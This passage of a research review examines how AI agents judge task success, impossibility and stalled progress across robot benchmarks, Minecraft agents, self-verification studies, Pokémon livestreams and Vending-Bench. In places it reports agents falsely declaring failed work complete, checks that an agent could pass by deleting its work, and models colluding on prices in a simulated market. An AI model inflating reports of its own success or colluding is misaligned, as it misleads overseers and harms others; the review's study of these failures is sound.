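| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |

Half of the objects are absent, so an agent that reached the room and always answered NOT-FOUND would be right about half the time. The best agents did only moderately better. The models are old, and stronger ones would probably find the room more often. The main results also combine two kinds of error: failing to recognise that an object is absent, and reporting that an object is absent when it is there.

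Su and colleagues examined ROAM's false NOT-FOUND answers separately. In 56% of them, the agent had failed to navigate to the room but answered as if the object were not there. In another 31%, it had trouble recognising the object, and in 13% it searched badly.

To discourage agents from giving up too soon, Su and colleagues also score the search itself. An episode earns nothing unless the agent reaches the room and answers correctly. Otherwise its score is

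*C* × ℓ/max(*p*, ℓ) × min(1, *p*/ℓ),

where *C* is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, *p* here is the distance it explored in the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Exploring half or twice the reference length halves the score. The best average was only 6.1%. Penalising a short search makes sense when the object is absent, but the formula also penalises an agent that sees the object from the doorway and correctly stops.

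### Robot policies that continue anyway

A vision-language-action model, or robot policy, turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Many of these policies have no way to report that a task is impossible, so researchers must infer a refusal from how the robot moves.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on 40 valid tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, and on 1,413 altered instructions that made those tasks impossible. It used versions of the policies already trained for LIBERO. The policies completed 79% to 99% of the valid tasks. Given an impossible instruction, they still completed the original task in 23% to 77% of attempts. When the instruction named something absent from the scene, they did so in 64% of attempts on average.

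A policy could fail to complete the original task without having refused it. Hou and colleagues looked at failed attempts where the same policy had succeeded with the valid instruction. On average, the robot's hand still moved 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had in the successful attempt, a pattern they call "Failed Persistence".

In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) analysed the internal activations of two policies and likewise found that the policies reacted comparatively little to instructions that named non-existent objects.

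Hou and colleagues also added a prompt that told the policies to check the instruction first and not to act if the instruction conflicted with the scene. OpenVLA then completed the original task 5.4 percentage points less often under impossible instructions, but its success on valid tasks fell by 20.2 points. For π₀-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted both policies in general, perhaps because they had been trained on short commands.

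In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy to detect false premises, reply in words and suggest an alternative. Their training data paired valid instructions with ones that mentioned absent objects or conditions. They report that this improved detection of false premises by 58.89% over baselines and increased successful responses to false-premise instructions by 27.89%. Neither figure measures how often the policy wrongly rejected valid instructions.

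### What a particular agent cannot do

A model can fail to recognise that a task is impossible even when it has been told what the robot can do. Yeke and colleagues told the models that the robot could only see, move and handle objects, but GPT-5.4 declined only 9% of the instructions that required another ability. In 188 cases, it instead proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch.

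Other limits become apparent only through experience. Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, describe agents that learn to predict whether they will succeed. One version adds five outputs to a model of the environment. Each estimates the chance, ψᵢ, that the agent will have succeeded by the end of one fifth of the longest allowed episode. Early success should make all five values high, and failure should make them all low. Before acting, the agent adjusts its internal state *s* to raise their sum:

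*s* ← *s* + β∇ₛ Σᵢ ψᵢ(*s*),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. It then chooses an action from the adjusted state.

A second version uses a language model. In older work, Valiente and Pilly report that MUSE agents solved unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld and one other environment more effectively than agents that relied only on prompts. The higher success rate doesn't show that the agents' predictions were accurate, because MUSE agents also learn from experience and try different strategies. When they predict failure, they look for a better plan, so the comparison doesn't test whether they give up at the right time.

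An agent can't tell from its past results whether a task is impossible or just beyond its own ability, since it fails every time in both cases. The agent that Hathidara trained to state its chances of success in ALFWorld has the same limitation, because it mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail. To tell the two apart, an agent needs either evidence about the cause of failure or the results of a more capable agent.

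Specialised checkers can detect narrower problems accurately. *Pre-VLA* (2026) trains a model to judge short sequences of planned robot movements before the robot carries them out. It caught 98% of the invalid sequences and wrongly rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Because most sequences were valid, 28% of its rejections were still mistakes. The checker judges whether the next movements are sound, not whether the robot can complete the task.

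### Noticing a loop

Evidence from embodied environments is thinnest on whether agents recognise stalled progress. Wei and colleagues found repeated commands in about a third of failed household episodes, but their count doesn't show whether the agents noticed. Lu and colleagues' exit question lists being stuck as only one of four reasons to stop. In public game runs, agents have sometimes declared themselves stuck, but these cases don't show how often agents are stuck without realising it.

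The closest controlled evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that models' confidence predicted errors about a single action less reliably than it predicted errors about overall progress. An agent that misjudges single actions may also be slow to notice that a series of them has achieved nothing, though the study didn't test this directly.

Research on software agents offers methods for finding loops, but there is limited evidence that they are accurate. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a model reads the record of a run and lists the steps at which the agent was stuck, which include error loops and several steps without meaningful progress. If it finds no stuck steps, the model is told to answer that the agent completed the task successfully, but an agent can fail without looping. Because the labels also come from a model, agreement with them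 wouldn't prove that another model had recognised real loops.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for limiting the cost of coding agents, uses a model to judge whether an agent is stuck, but only after a hand-written rule has flagged a possible loop. The model receives a summary that includes the last 24 actions, and its prompt instructs it to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. This design protects useful work from interruption, but the model can't catch a loop that the rule misses.

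A business case in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* shows that noticing a lack of progress may not stop an agent from judging its work successful. An agent system worked on a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own work after each cycle. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The system recognised the stagnation, but it counted new analysis as progress, so it could accept an analysis of the stagnation as another success. It began to release work after its operators switched to an outside check based on real results. This was a single case without a control group.

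Simulators would allow a much better test for embodied agents. Researchers could save the state whenever an agent declares itself stuck, and at comparable moments when it doesn't. They could then let the same agent continue several times from each saved state, and have a stronger agent try too. If the original agent almost always fails and the stronger one often succeeds, the original agent was stuck. This would show how often the agent failed to notice it was stuck and how often it gave up on a task it would have completed.

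## Agents that learn or retry on the strength of their own judgement

The YES/NO exit check in the text environments only ended an episode. In other systems, the agent's judgement of one attempt also determines what it does next. If it judges that it succeeded, it saves its solution for later or moves on to a new task. If it judges that it failed, it tries again, changes its plan or gives up.

The systems that established this approach date from 2023. Their developers showed that the systems outperformed simpler agents, but rarely measured how often the systems' judgements were correct. Tests of such judgements, mostly on planning puzzles and software tasks, found frequent errors.

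### What each error costs

An agent that wrongly judges a task complete stops trying too early. If the system saves skills, it also stores a program that doesn't work, and later programs may rely on it. If one stored skill in ten is broken, a task that needs five of them will succeed only 59% of the time. Failing to recognize a success usually does less harm, because the agent repeats work it has already done. But the task can still fail if the next attempt starts from scratch and goes wrong.

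When an agent retries until it claims success, false claims of success limit what retrying can achieve, while missed successes mainly make it slower. If attempts are independent and unlimited, the chance that the agent stops on a real success equals the share of its success claims that are true. The invented agent from the first section, which succeeds in 30% of its attempts and claims success after 40% of its failures, would stop on a real success only about half the time, even with unlimited attempts. With perfect judgement, it would succeed 76% of the time within four attempts and approach 100% with more. If it never falsely claimed success but missed half its real successes, it would also approach 100%, but would need 6.7 attempts on average instead of 3.3.

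Some tasks are too hard for the agent, and each retry gives it another chance to mistake a failure for a success. If it falsely claimed success after 40% of failures, it would make at least one false claim in four failed attempts 87% of the time. *Bounded Loops* makes the same point about automatic checks on software agents. GPT-6 Astra declared 71% of its failed RUIBench attempts complete, so a loop that relied on those claims would retry after only 29% of its failures.

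A self-check that is often wrong can still improve a system. The invented agent wrongly accepts 40% of its failures, but retrying raises its success rate from 30% to about 50%.

### Voyager's skill library

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that explores Minecraft and collects skills. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as mining three logs, and writes a program to carry it out. After the program runs, a separate GPT-4 call judges from the task and the agent's state whether the task succeeded. If so, the program is added to a skill library, where later programs can reuse it. If not, GPT-4 suggests a correction and rewrites the program. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

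Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds. When Wang and colleagues removed its check on whether each task was complete, it found 73% fewer, a bigger drop than when they removed any other kind of feedback. But the version without the check always spent four rounds on each task, even if the first program had worked. If each round of code counts towards the 160, it could attempt only 40 tasks. Part of the drop may therefore come from this fixed schedule. The comparison would have been fairer if this version had moved on whenever a program ran without an error, a rule that Wang and colleagues used for one of the rival agents.

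The ablation (a test that removes one component) shows that the check helped Voyager, but it doesn't measure how often the check's verdicts were right. Many of those verdicts should have been easy. The available version of GPT-4 had no visual input, so it judged from a text description of the agent's state. For mining and smelting, its prompt limited the check to the inventory. In the prompt's worked examples, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it has eaten.

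These rules can produce false successes because GPT-4 received the final inventory but not the starting one. If the agent already had three logs, a program that mined none could pass the check and enter the library. Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 sometimes missed a real success because it failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. They give no rate for either error.

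The inventory gives little information about whether a house has the right shape. When Voyager built a house and a portal, people, rather than GPT-4, judged the structures.

### Reflexion's hand-written rule

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt and read up to three of these notes before the next one. They tested it on the 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The simulator signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has stalled, so the system needs some way to decide when to stop and reflect.

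Shinn and colleagues tried two ways of judging an attempt. One used a GPT model to classify it. The other used a hand-written rule that stopped the attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The well-known result, 130 of 134 tasks solved over a series of trials, comes from the rule, so it is not evidence that a language model can judge its own attempts. The agent also could not end a task with a false success, because the simulator determined when it had succeeded.

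One of the paper's examples shows how an inaccurate note could still help. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp there. In its note, the agent blamed the failure on looking for the mug before the lamp. On the next attempt, it again took the mug first, but stayed at desk 1 and succeeded. The diagnosis therefore seems to have been wrong, but the note helped because it included the lamp's location.

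Shinn and colleagues did measure how accurate the model's verdicts were in programming, where it wrote its own tests and submitted a program once it passed them. On the Python problems in HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On the Python problems in MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and the score fell from 80% to 77%.

Shinn and colleagues blame the false successes for that fall, because they make the agent submit a wrong program and stop. But on MBPP problems translated into Rust, the false-success rate was also about 16%, and the score rose from 71% to 75%. Missed successes may have contributed to the fall in Python, where 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct, so the agent often tried to repair working programs.

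Later systems kept parts of this design. *Re-ReST* (2024) used the same rule to decide when an ALFWorld agent should reflect, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an evaluator inspired by the ALFWorld one. But a self-check is not enough for such an agent to succeed. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's check to a Minecraft version of Reflexion, which found only five items in each of three runs. The agent was told only to explore and collect as many items as possible, so the check had no series of small tasks to judge.

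### Splitting a task after a reported failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, used the model's own verdict to decide when to break a task into parts. GPT-3.5 first tries the whole task and ends with "task completed" or "task failed". If it reports failure, another call to the model divides the task into a few steps. The agent then tries each step and divides it again if necessary. If GPT-3.5 wrongly reports success, the agent does not divide a task that needs dividing.

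The method raised GPT-3.5's success rate on ALFWorld from 43.3% to 71.6%. Keeping the best of three separate attempts raised it only to 47.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from dividing the task.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the model's estimate of its success rate with the true rate. The estimate was slightly too high on ALFWorld and the crafting game TextCraft, and more than 30 percentage points too high on the simulated shop WebShop. They attribute the difference to the goals, because an agent either has an item or doesn't, while a product can partly match a customer's request.

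ADaPT's true success rate on WebShop was 44%. If the 30-point gap applies to the same runs, the agent claimed success in at least 74% of them. At most about 60% of those claims would then be true, and the agent would have claimed success in more than half of the runs it failed.

The small gaps on ALFWorld and TextCraft are weaker evidence of good judgement than they appear. In a comparison of overall rates, a false success cancels out a missed one, so the model could have made many more errors than the gaps reflect. The comparison also covers only whole tasks, but ADaPT relies on the model's verdict on each step as well.

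### A monitor that can answer "unknown"

A judge that can only answer yes or no has to guess when it lacks evidence. In *S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a leader assigns Minecraft tasks to several workers, and a language model monitors progress. The prompt lets the monitor answer "success", "fail" or "unknown".

In practice, "unknown" mostly means that a task is still in progress. The prompt calls for this label when a worker has only acknowledged an instruction or announced that it is starting. The label keeps the leader from treating unfinished work as a failure, but it doesn't show that the monitor recognises ambiguous evidence.

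The monitor relies on the workers' messages, which include their own reports of success or failure, their inventories and sometimes the contents of nearby chests. It could therefore accept a worker's false claim. The *S-Agents* experiments measured how long tasks took and how many rounds of planning they needed, but not how often the monitor was right.

### The objection from planning puzzles

Self-checking is attractive partly because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. A computer may need a long time to colour a network so that no two connected points share a colour, but it can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that this advantage carries over to language models. They argue that the theoretical difficulty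 of each task is irrelevant if a model produces both answers and verdicts by approximately recalling similar text.

GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring, Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same puzzle with unrelated words. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a second GPT-4 call judged and criticised it, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison condition, a program that is always right judged the solution instead and told GPT-4 only whether it was correct.

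The first three columns of figures show the share of problems solved. The last two come from larger tests of GPT-4's verdicts.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
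| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

GPT-4 was a worse judge of its own solutions than the program was on every kind of problem. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected almost every correct solution, and the loop then replaced them with worse ones. Its accuracy as a judge was 72% and 80% on these two, but its balanced accuracy was 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

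The results are more mixed than the "significant performance collapse" described in the paper's abstract. With self-checking, the score fell by only two problems in the Game of 24 and rose by 15 points in Blocksworld. Some of that rise may come from having more attempts, as Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) pointed out in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, when they got the same two Blocksworld scores in an earlier test.

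The earlier test also shows how retrying accumulates false successes. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the last plan from each of the 100 runs. GPT-4 had approved 92 of these plans, and 38 of those were invalid. Since 45 of the last plans were invalid in total, it had approved 84% of the invalid ones. In the later test, it accepted only 19% of wrong plans. The tests may differ in other ways, but the stopping rule can explain much of the difference. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so the last plans include nearly all of its mistaken approvals. If it independently accepted each wrong plan 19% of the time, it would approve at least one of 15 wrong plans about 95% of the time.

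Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without criticism, sending it the same prompt up to 15 times, without showing it earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. It solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the four kinds of problem, close to its results when it was told that an answer was wrong. They conclude that most of the benefit came from many guesses and a checker that makes no mistakes. More detailed feedback clearly helped only in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised the score to 87%.

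### Replies and newer models

One reply is that these puzzles differ from acting in an environment. GPT-4 had to check a Blocksworld plan by working out what every move would do, whereas Voyager's judge saw the state of the game after the program had run. Notes from earlier attempts can also be more useful in a household task, where they record hidden facts such as a lamp's location, than in a puzzle that gives all the information at the start.

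Prasad and colleagues make a version of this reply. They argue that models could reliably recognise success in the tasks studied from the text the environment returned, and suggest outside verifiers for tasks where models can't do this. But their WebShop result shows that such text is not always enough.

A second reply is that the judge needs better questions. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tested judges for agents that research questions online. Simpler judges caught obvious failures but accepted many wrong answers. A judge that couldn't break its work into parts tended to redo the whole task, and so repeated the agent's reasoning errors. Giving the judge small, specific questions improved its F1 score for finding errors by 12% to 48%.

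GPT-4's scores on these puzzles are also out of date, because current models reason far better. Research on newer reasoning models shows that self-checking can be a real part of how they work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the training recipe of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to train a model on a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24. Disabling as few as three of its attention heads, components that move information between words, could stop it from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. The study located part of the checking process but didn't measure how often the verdicts are right.

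Training can also favour lenient checking. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) studied very small models that check their own reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning made most of their steps more accurate on familiar kinds of problem. With fewer wrong steps to catch, accepting wrong steps reduced the total reward less, so a bias towards acceptance became more rewarding. The same models improved little, if at all, on unfamiliar problems, where careful checking would matter more.

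*As Expected?* (2026) has the most direct recent test of an agent's verdicts on its own actions. Before an action, the agent writes down what it expects to observe. Afterwards, the same model compares this expectation with the actual observation, and the agent interrupts its plan if they don't match. Qwen3.6-Flash agreed with human labels in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) and in 44 of 68 hard cases (65%), which required it to interpret changes in objects or in the relations between them. Because there were only 68 hard cases, the margin of error for the 65% figure is about 11 points either way.

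A newer model still made many errors when it had to interpret the observation. The test covers single actions rather than completed tasks, but a system that checks every action would make such errors repeatedly.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* argues that an agent with an open-ended goal should not grade its own progress. In its main experiment, an agent repeatedly revised its work, and simulated users that the agent could not access judged whether each revision had helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no improvement or made the work worse. When the system accepted revisions based on the agent's own claims, later changes reduced its best result by 19%.

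Using a separate model as the judge didn't solve the problem, even though it read the work, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the revisions it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge accepted no revisions that made things worse. The study concludes that what the judge can observe matters more than how capable it is.

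The agent got better results when an evaluator with access to the simulated users judged its revisions than when it judged them itself. Telling the agent only whether this evaluator had accepted a revision worked almost as well as giving it the measurements, with average scores of 110.0 and 113.0. Stechly and colleagues likewise found that a correct verdict usually mattered more than detailed feedback.

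This small pilot did not test embodied agents, and its developers left other models and tasks for later work. The evidence from robots only partly supports its conclusion. An agent can't judge an outcome that its cameras don't show, but agents in RUIBench often declared success even when the final images showed that they had failed, so how they used their observations also mattered.

An outside check can also be wrong. The best models that judge recordings of unfamiliar robots are right a little less than 80% of the time, and even fixed programs have gaps. *Bounded Loops* proposes that a separate check the agent can't alter, and never the agent's own claim, should decide whether a task is complete. Its developers examined their own published checks for software tasks and found 47 faulty ones that had passed review.

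These checks passed when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing, so an agent could pass them by deleting its work. A later audit found three checks elsewhere in the system that each took their answer from the thing they were meant to check. The Minecraft systems have similar weaknesses. A hunger bar that was full from the start would satisfy Voyager's test for eating, and the monitor in *S-Agents* accepts a worker's own report as evidence.

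*Bounded Loops* also offers a rule that accepts an attempt only if both the model and a fixed check approve it. The model can then reject a success, but it can't cause more failures to be accepted, because it can't override a failed check. A household robot could apply this rule wherever a sensor can confirm part of the goal, such as a closed door, although it would sometimes repeat finished work.

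## Long game runs observed in public

In early 2025, while playing *Pokémon Red* on a public livestream, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of completed goals although it had not got through the cave. It acted on this mistake for days.

In most of the tests described so far, an episode ends within about a hundred steps. A public game run can last tens of thousands of steps, far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent relies on its own notes and summaries. A wrong judgement in those notes can affect every later decision.

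Viewers of these runs see the model's written reasoning next to the game screen, so they can compare the model's conclusions with the actual state of the game. The runs can't provide an error rate, however, because observers write about the memorable failures and leave out the thousands of correct judgements, and because developers change the harness from one run to the next.

### A cave wrongly marked as cleared

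A player of *Pokémon Red* has to cross Mt. Moon, a maze of caves, to reach Cerulean City. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center visited. Mills reports in *The blackout strategy* that this happened to Claude partway through Mt. Moon. Claude woke up at the center before the cave but concluded that it was on the far side. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* adds that Claude then deleted its notes on Mt. Moon.

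From then on, whenever Claude was in the cave, it inferred that it had gone backwards. It decided to lose battles on purpose to return to the Pokémon Center, wrote this plan into a file, and carried it out at least eight times in a row. Its notes listed the center as past the cave, so every return looked like a success. The place names didn't expose the error, because the roads on both sides of Mt. Moon are called Route 4.

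The harness included a critic, a second copy of Claude that was supposed to catch such mistakes. Mills reports that the critic instead reinforced Claude's false belief that it had beaten Mt. Moon. Claude got through after a little under three days. According to one viewer, this happened because the critic eventually detected that Claude was in a loop.

### Why a false note survives

Liu explains in *Claude Plays Pokemon* that the harness had Claude summarize its history when it grew too long. A summary tends to keep the conclusion and drop the observations behind it. A model that later reads "cleared Mt. Moon" can't see the screen that would have contradicted it or tell that the entry began as a guess. *On getting unstuck* (2026) describes Claude writing down guesses and accepting them as fact.

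The prompt may have made this worse. According to Liu, Anthropic said it included a reminder to use the knowledge base rather than trust the model's own knowledge. That is a sensible guard against half-remembered facts about the game, but it also gives the model more reason to trust a false note.

Independent developer Joel Zhang built a similar harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played *Pokémon Blue*. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, both harnesses used summaries and a critic, but Gemini also got more detailed text labels and a text map. Gemini's harness summarized the history every 100 turns. If the model had a 5% chance of correcting a false entry at each summary, the entry would last 20 summaries on average, or 2,000 turns.

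Gemini once confused *Pokémon Blue* with a later remake and spent many hours looking for tea, which doesn't exist in *Pokémon Blue*. In the remake, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard to get past him, but in *Pokémon Blue* the guard accepts a drink from a vending machine. Gemini's lists of goals and its critic sometimes kept such errors going.

In its second run, Gemini was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind. The run took 406.5 hours instead of 813, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. Zhang had also changed other parts of the setup, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the prompt.

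Keeping some of the original evidence can help an agent correct itself. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), an account by Julian Bradshaw and a friend who followed the runs, describes an example involving Claude Opus 4.7, which could save screenshots. The model mistook a Pokémon Center for a shop because the building had a blue roof. When it later saw the real shop, it checked its screenshot and worked out that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center.

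### What the later Claude models got wrong

The table lists mistakes by three later models, mostly from that account and an earlier one in the same series, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025). A step here is one round of reasoning followed by one or more button presses.

| Model | What it concluded | What was true | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | It could enter a gym by an open path or by cutting through the roof | It had to cut down a tree beside its route | It left after about 8,000 steps, returned over 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost at once |
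| Opus 4.5 | A grey wall, and elsewhere a pair of tables, was the elevator it needed | The elevator was somewhere else | It got through the building after many more hours |
| Opus 4.5 | The key it needed was not an item lying on the ground | The key was lying on the ground | It picked up the key by chance, after just over 50,000 steps in the building |
| Opus 4.6 | There might be no switch for a boulder to press | The switch was there | It stayed stuck for months |
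| Opus 4.7 | A locked door was a conveyor belt | Its key opened the door | It left and solved the problem after coming back |

Opus 4.5 had walked past the key before, sometimes mistaking it for a character in the game. It then picked the key up on one visit for no apparent reason, not because it had corrected its belief. Someone who saw only the completed goal would not know that the model had been wrong for weeks.

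The model stopped making two of the other mistakes after it left and came back, perhaps because its recent history no longer centred on the failed approach. That would fit the RUIBench result in which a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra recognised failures that the acting agent had missed. But the Pokémon models had also gained experience of the game by then.

Observers disagree about whether Opus 4.6 could see the switch it missed. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* states that it couldn't. A viewer replied that the model could see an unusual tile but often dismissed it as an item or decoration. The viewer added that the model once wrote down what the switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If so, part of the problem was reasoning and memory rather than vision.

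### Stuck, broken or only slow

Another run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended because the model never talked to a character called Bill, which it had to do to continue. It kept going around the same buildings and sometimes wrongly suggested that the game was broken.

*On getting unstuck* also mentions a formal letter in which Claude asked for the game to be reset. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled the list that includes this letter, and the list doesn't give the state of the game at the time, so readers can't tell from the letter whether the request was justified.

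Gemini 2.5 Pro once met a real obstacle on a sloping road that constantly pushes the player south. It landed on a square whose only exit was to the north, and walking out required faster button presses than the harness allowed. After about four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town. It had correctly judged that its usual methods didn't work, but concluding that the game could not continue would have been a mistake.

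People watching the runs misjudged them too. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026), viewers often declared Opus 4.5's run doomed and called for the developer to step in, but the model then stumbled on a solution. Its chance of success at any moment was low but not zero, and it had almost unlimited steps.

Opus 4.7 changed its approach more readily, but another viewer reported that it often left a dungeon it could have finished, did something else and had to travel back. Noticing a lack of progress saves time only if the agent can also tell whether more attempts would help.

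### A business that was not closed

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests similar long-term judgement with a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered products by email, waited for delivery and told a second agent to stock the machine. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) of its history but could save notes in several databases. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

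Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average result, but in its shortest run it concluded too early that its orders had arrived, so the second agent had nothing to put in the machine. Sonnet also thought that ten days without sales would end the run, when the rule was that a run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Sonnet sent a notice that it was closing the business, but the business was still open. When the daily fee continued, Sonnet tried to contact the FBI. It did not recover from the original mistake and stopped running the machine.

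Backlund and Petersson report that every model had runs that derailed, but don't give a count. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs and o3-mini in four of five. Six of the nine models had at least one run without a single sale. These figures don't measure how often a false belief caused the business to do badly.

The failures showed no clear link to when the agent's history filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them. Sonnet wrote a daily summary in its notes but never retrieved it. A model can therefore prolong a mistake by building on its own recent text, as well as by relying on false notes.

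Newer models face a harder version that covers a full simulated year and includes late and failed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. These deliveries give a model more chances to make Sonnet's mistake. Recent reports describe other problems. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the company that built the test, concerns misconduct that a model rationalises. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes three models that coordinated prices, one of which soon undercut the agreed minimum. Claude Opus 5 finished that test with the highest average balance, $11,182.

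An agent that usually lost track of its deliveries could hardly earn that much, so the earnings are good evidence that complete breakdowns have become less common among the best models. They are weaker evidence about smaller misjudgements, because an average balance can obscure a bad run and doesn't show what the agent believed.

### Levels won for the wrong reason

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In May 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, examined 160 recorded runs for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

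In one game, Opus 4.7 found a correct way to rotate and place objects by step 23, but by step 60 it was mistaking changes in the top row for progress. It scored zero on that game. Neither this case nor the others described is a simple false claim to have solved a level.

In another game, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions but misunderstood why its actions worked. It thought that clicking teleported the active character. The first level could be solved under this theory, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 kept using the theory and never recovered.

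The success signal was accurate, but it strengthened the false belief. A check that confirms only the outcome can't detect this problem, and a Minecraft agent that saves every program that passes such a check runs the same risk.

The two models scored only 0.43% and 0.18% overall, but newer models have scored much higher with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's notes as unusually precise records of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans.

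Astra's score also depended on the harness. At the same reasoning setting, it rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with a second harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condensed long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had already blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the loss of reasoning after each action. Keeping its reasoning may help a model see why it reached a conclusion and revise that conclusion, but the scores don't measure how many false beliefs it formed or corrected.

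In a third setup, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it then observed. A routine check like this could have exposed Claude's false note about Mt. Moon, because the expected road to Cerulean City was not there.

### How much of the improvement comes from the harness

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. Its harness had new tools for enlarging parts of the screen and saving images, and let it send more button presses in one step. But the developer had removed other help over time, including the critic and hints for interpreting images. Opus 4.7 could see the boulder switches without the enlarging tool, so the model's better vision probably explains much of its success. It was also lucky to have thrown away an item that earlier models had used to leave caves, because leaving reset their progress.

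No one has run the older models in the newer harness, and step counts for Opus 4.7 aren't comparable because each step could contain more actions. A better comparison is between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps, while four stretches of Opus 4.5's journey there add up to about 199,000. This is strong evidence that Opus 4.6 is the better player, though smaller harness changes may have contributed to the difference, and fewer steps don't necessarily mean fewer false beliefs.

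Other recent models have finished Pokémon games. GPT-5.1 completed *Pokémon Crystal* in 9,454 steps using a map that filled in as the model explored. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Fable 5's result is the better evidence that a model can now keep track of a long game with little support.

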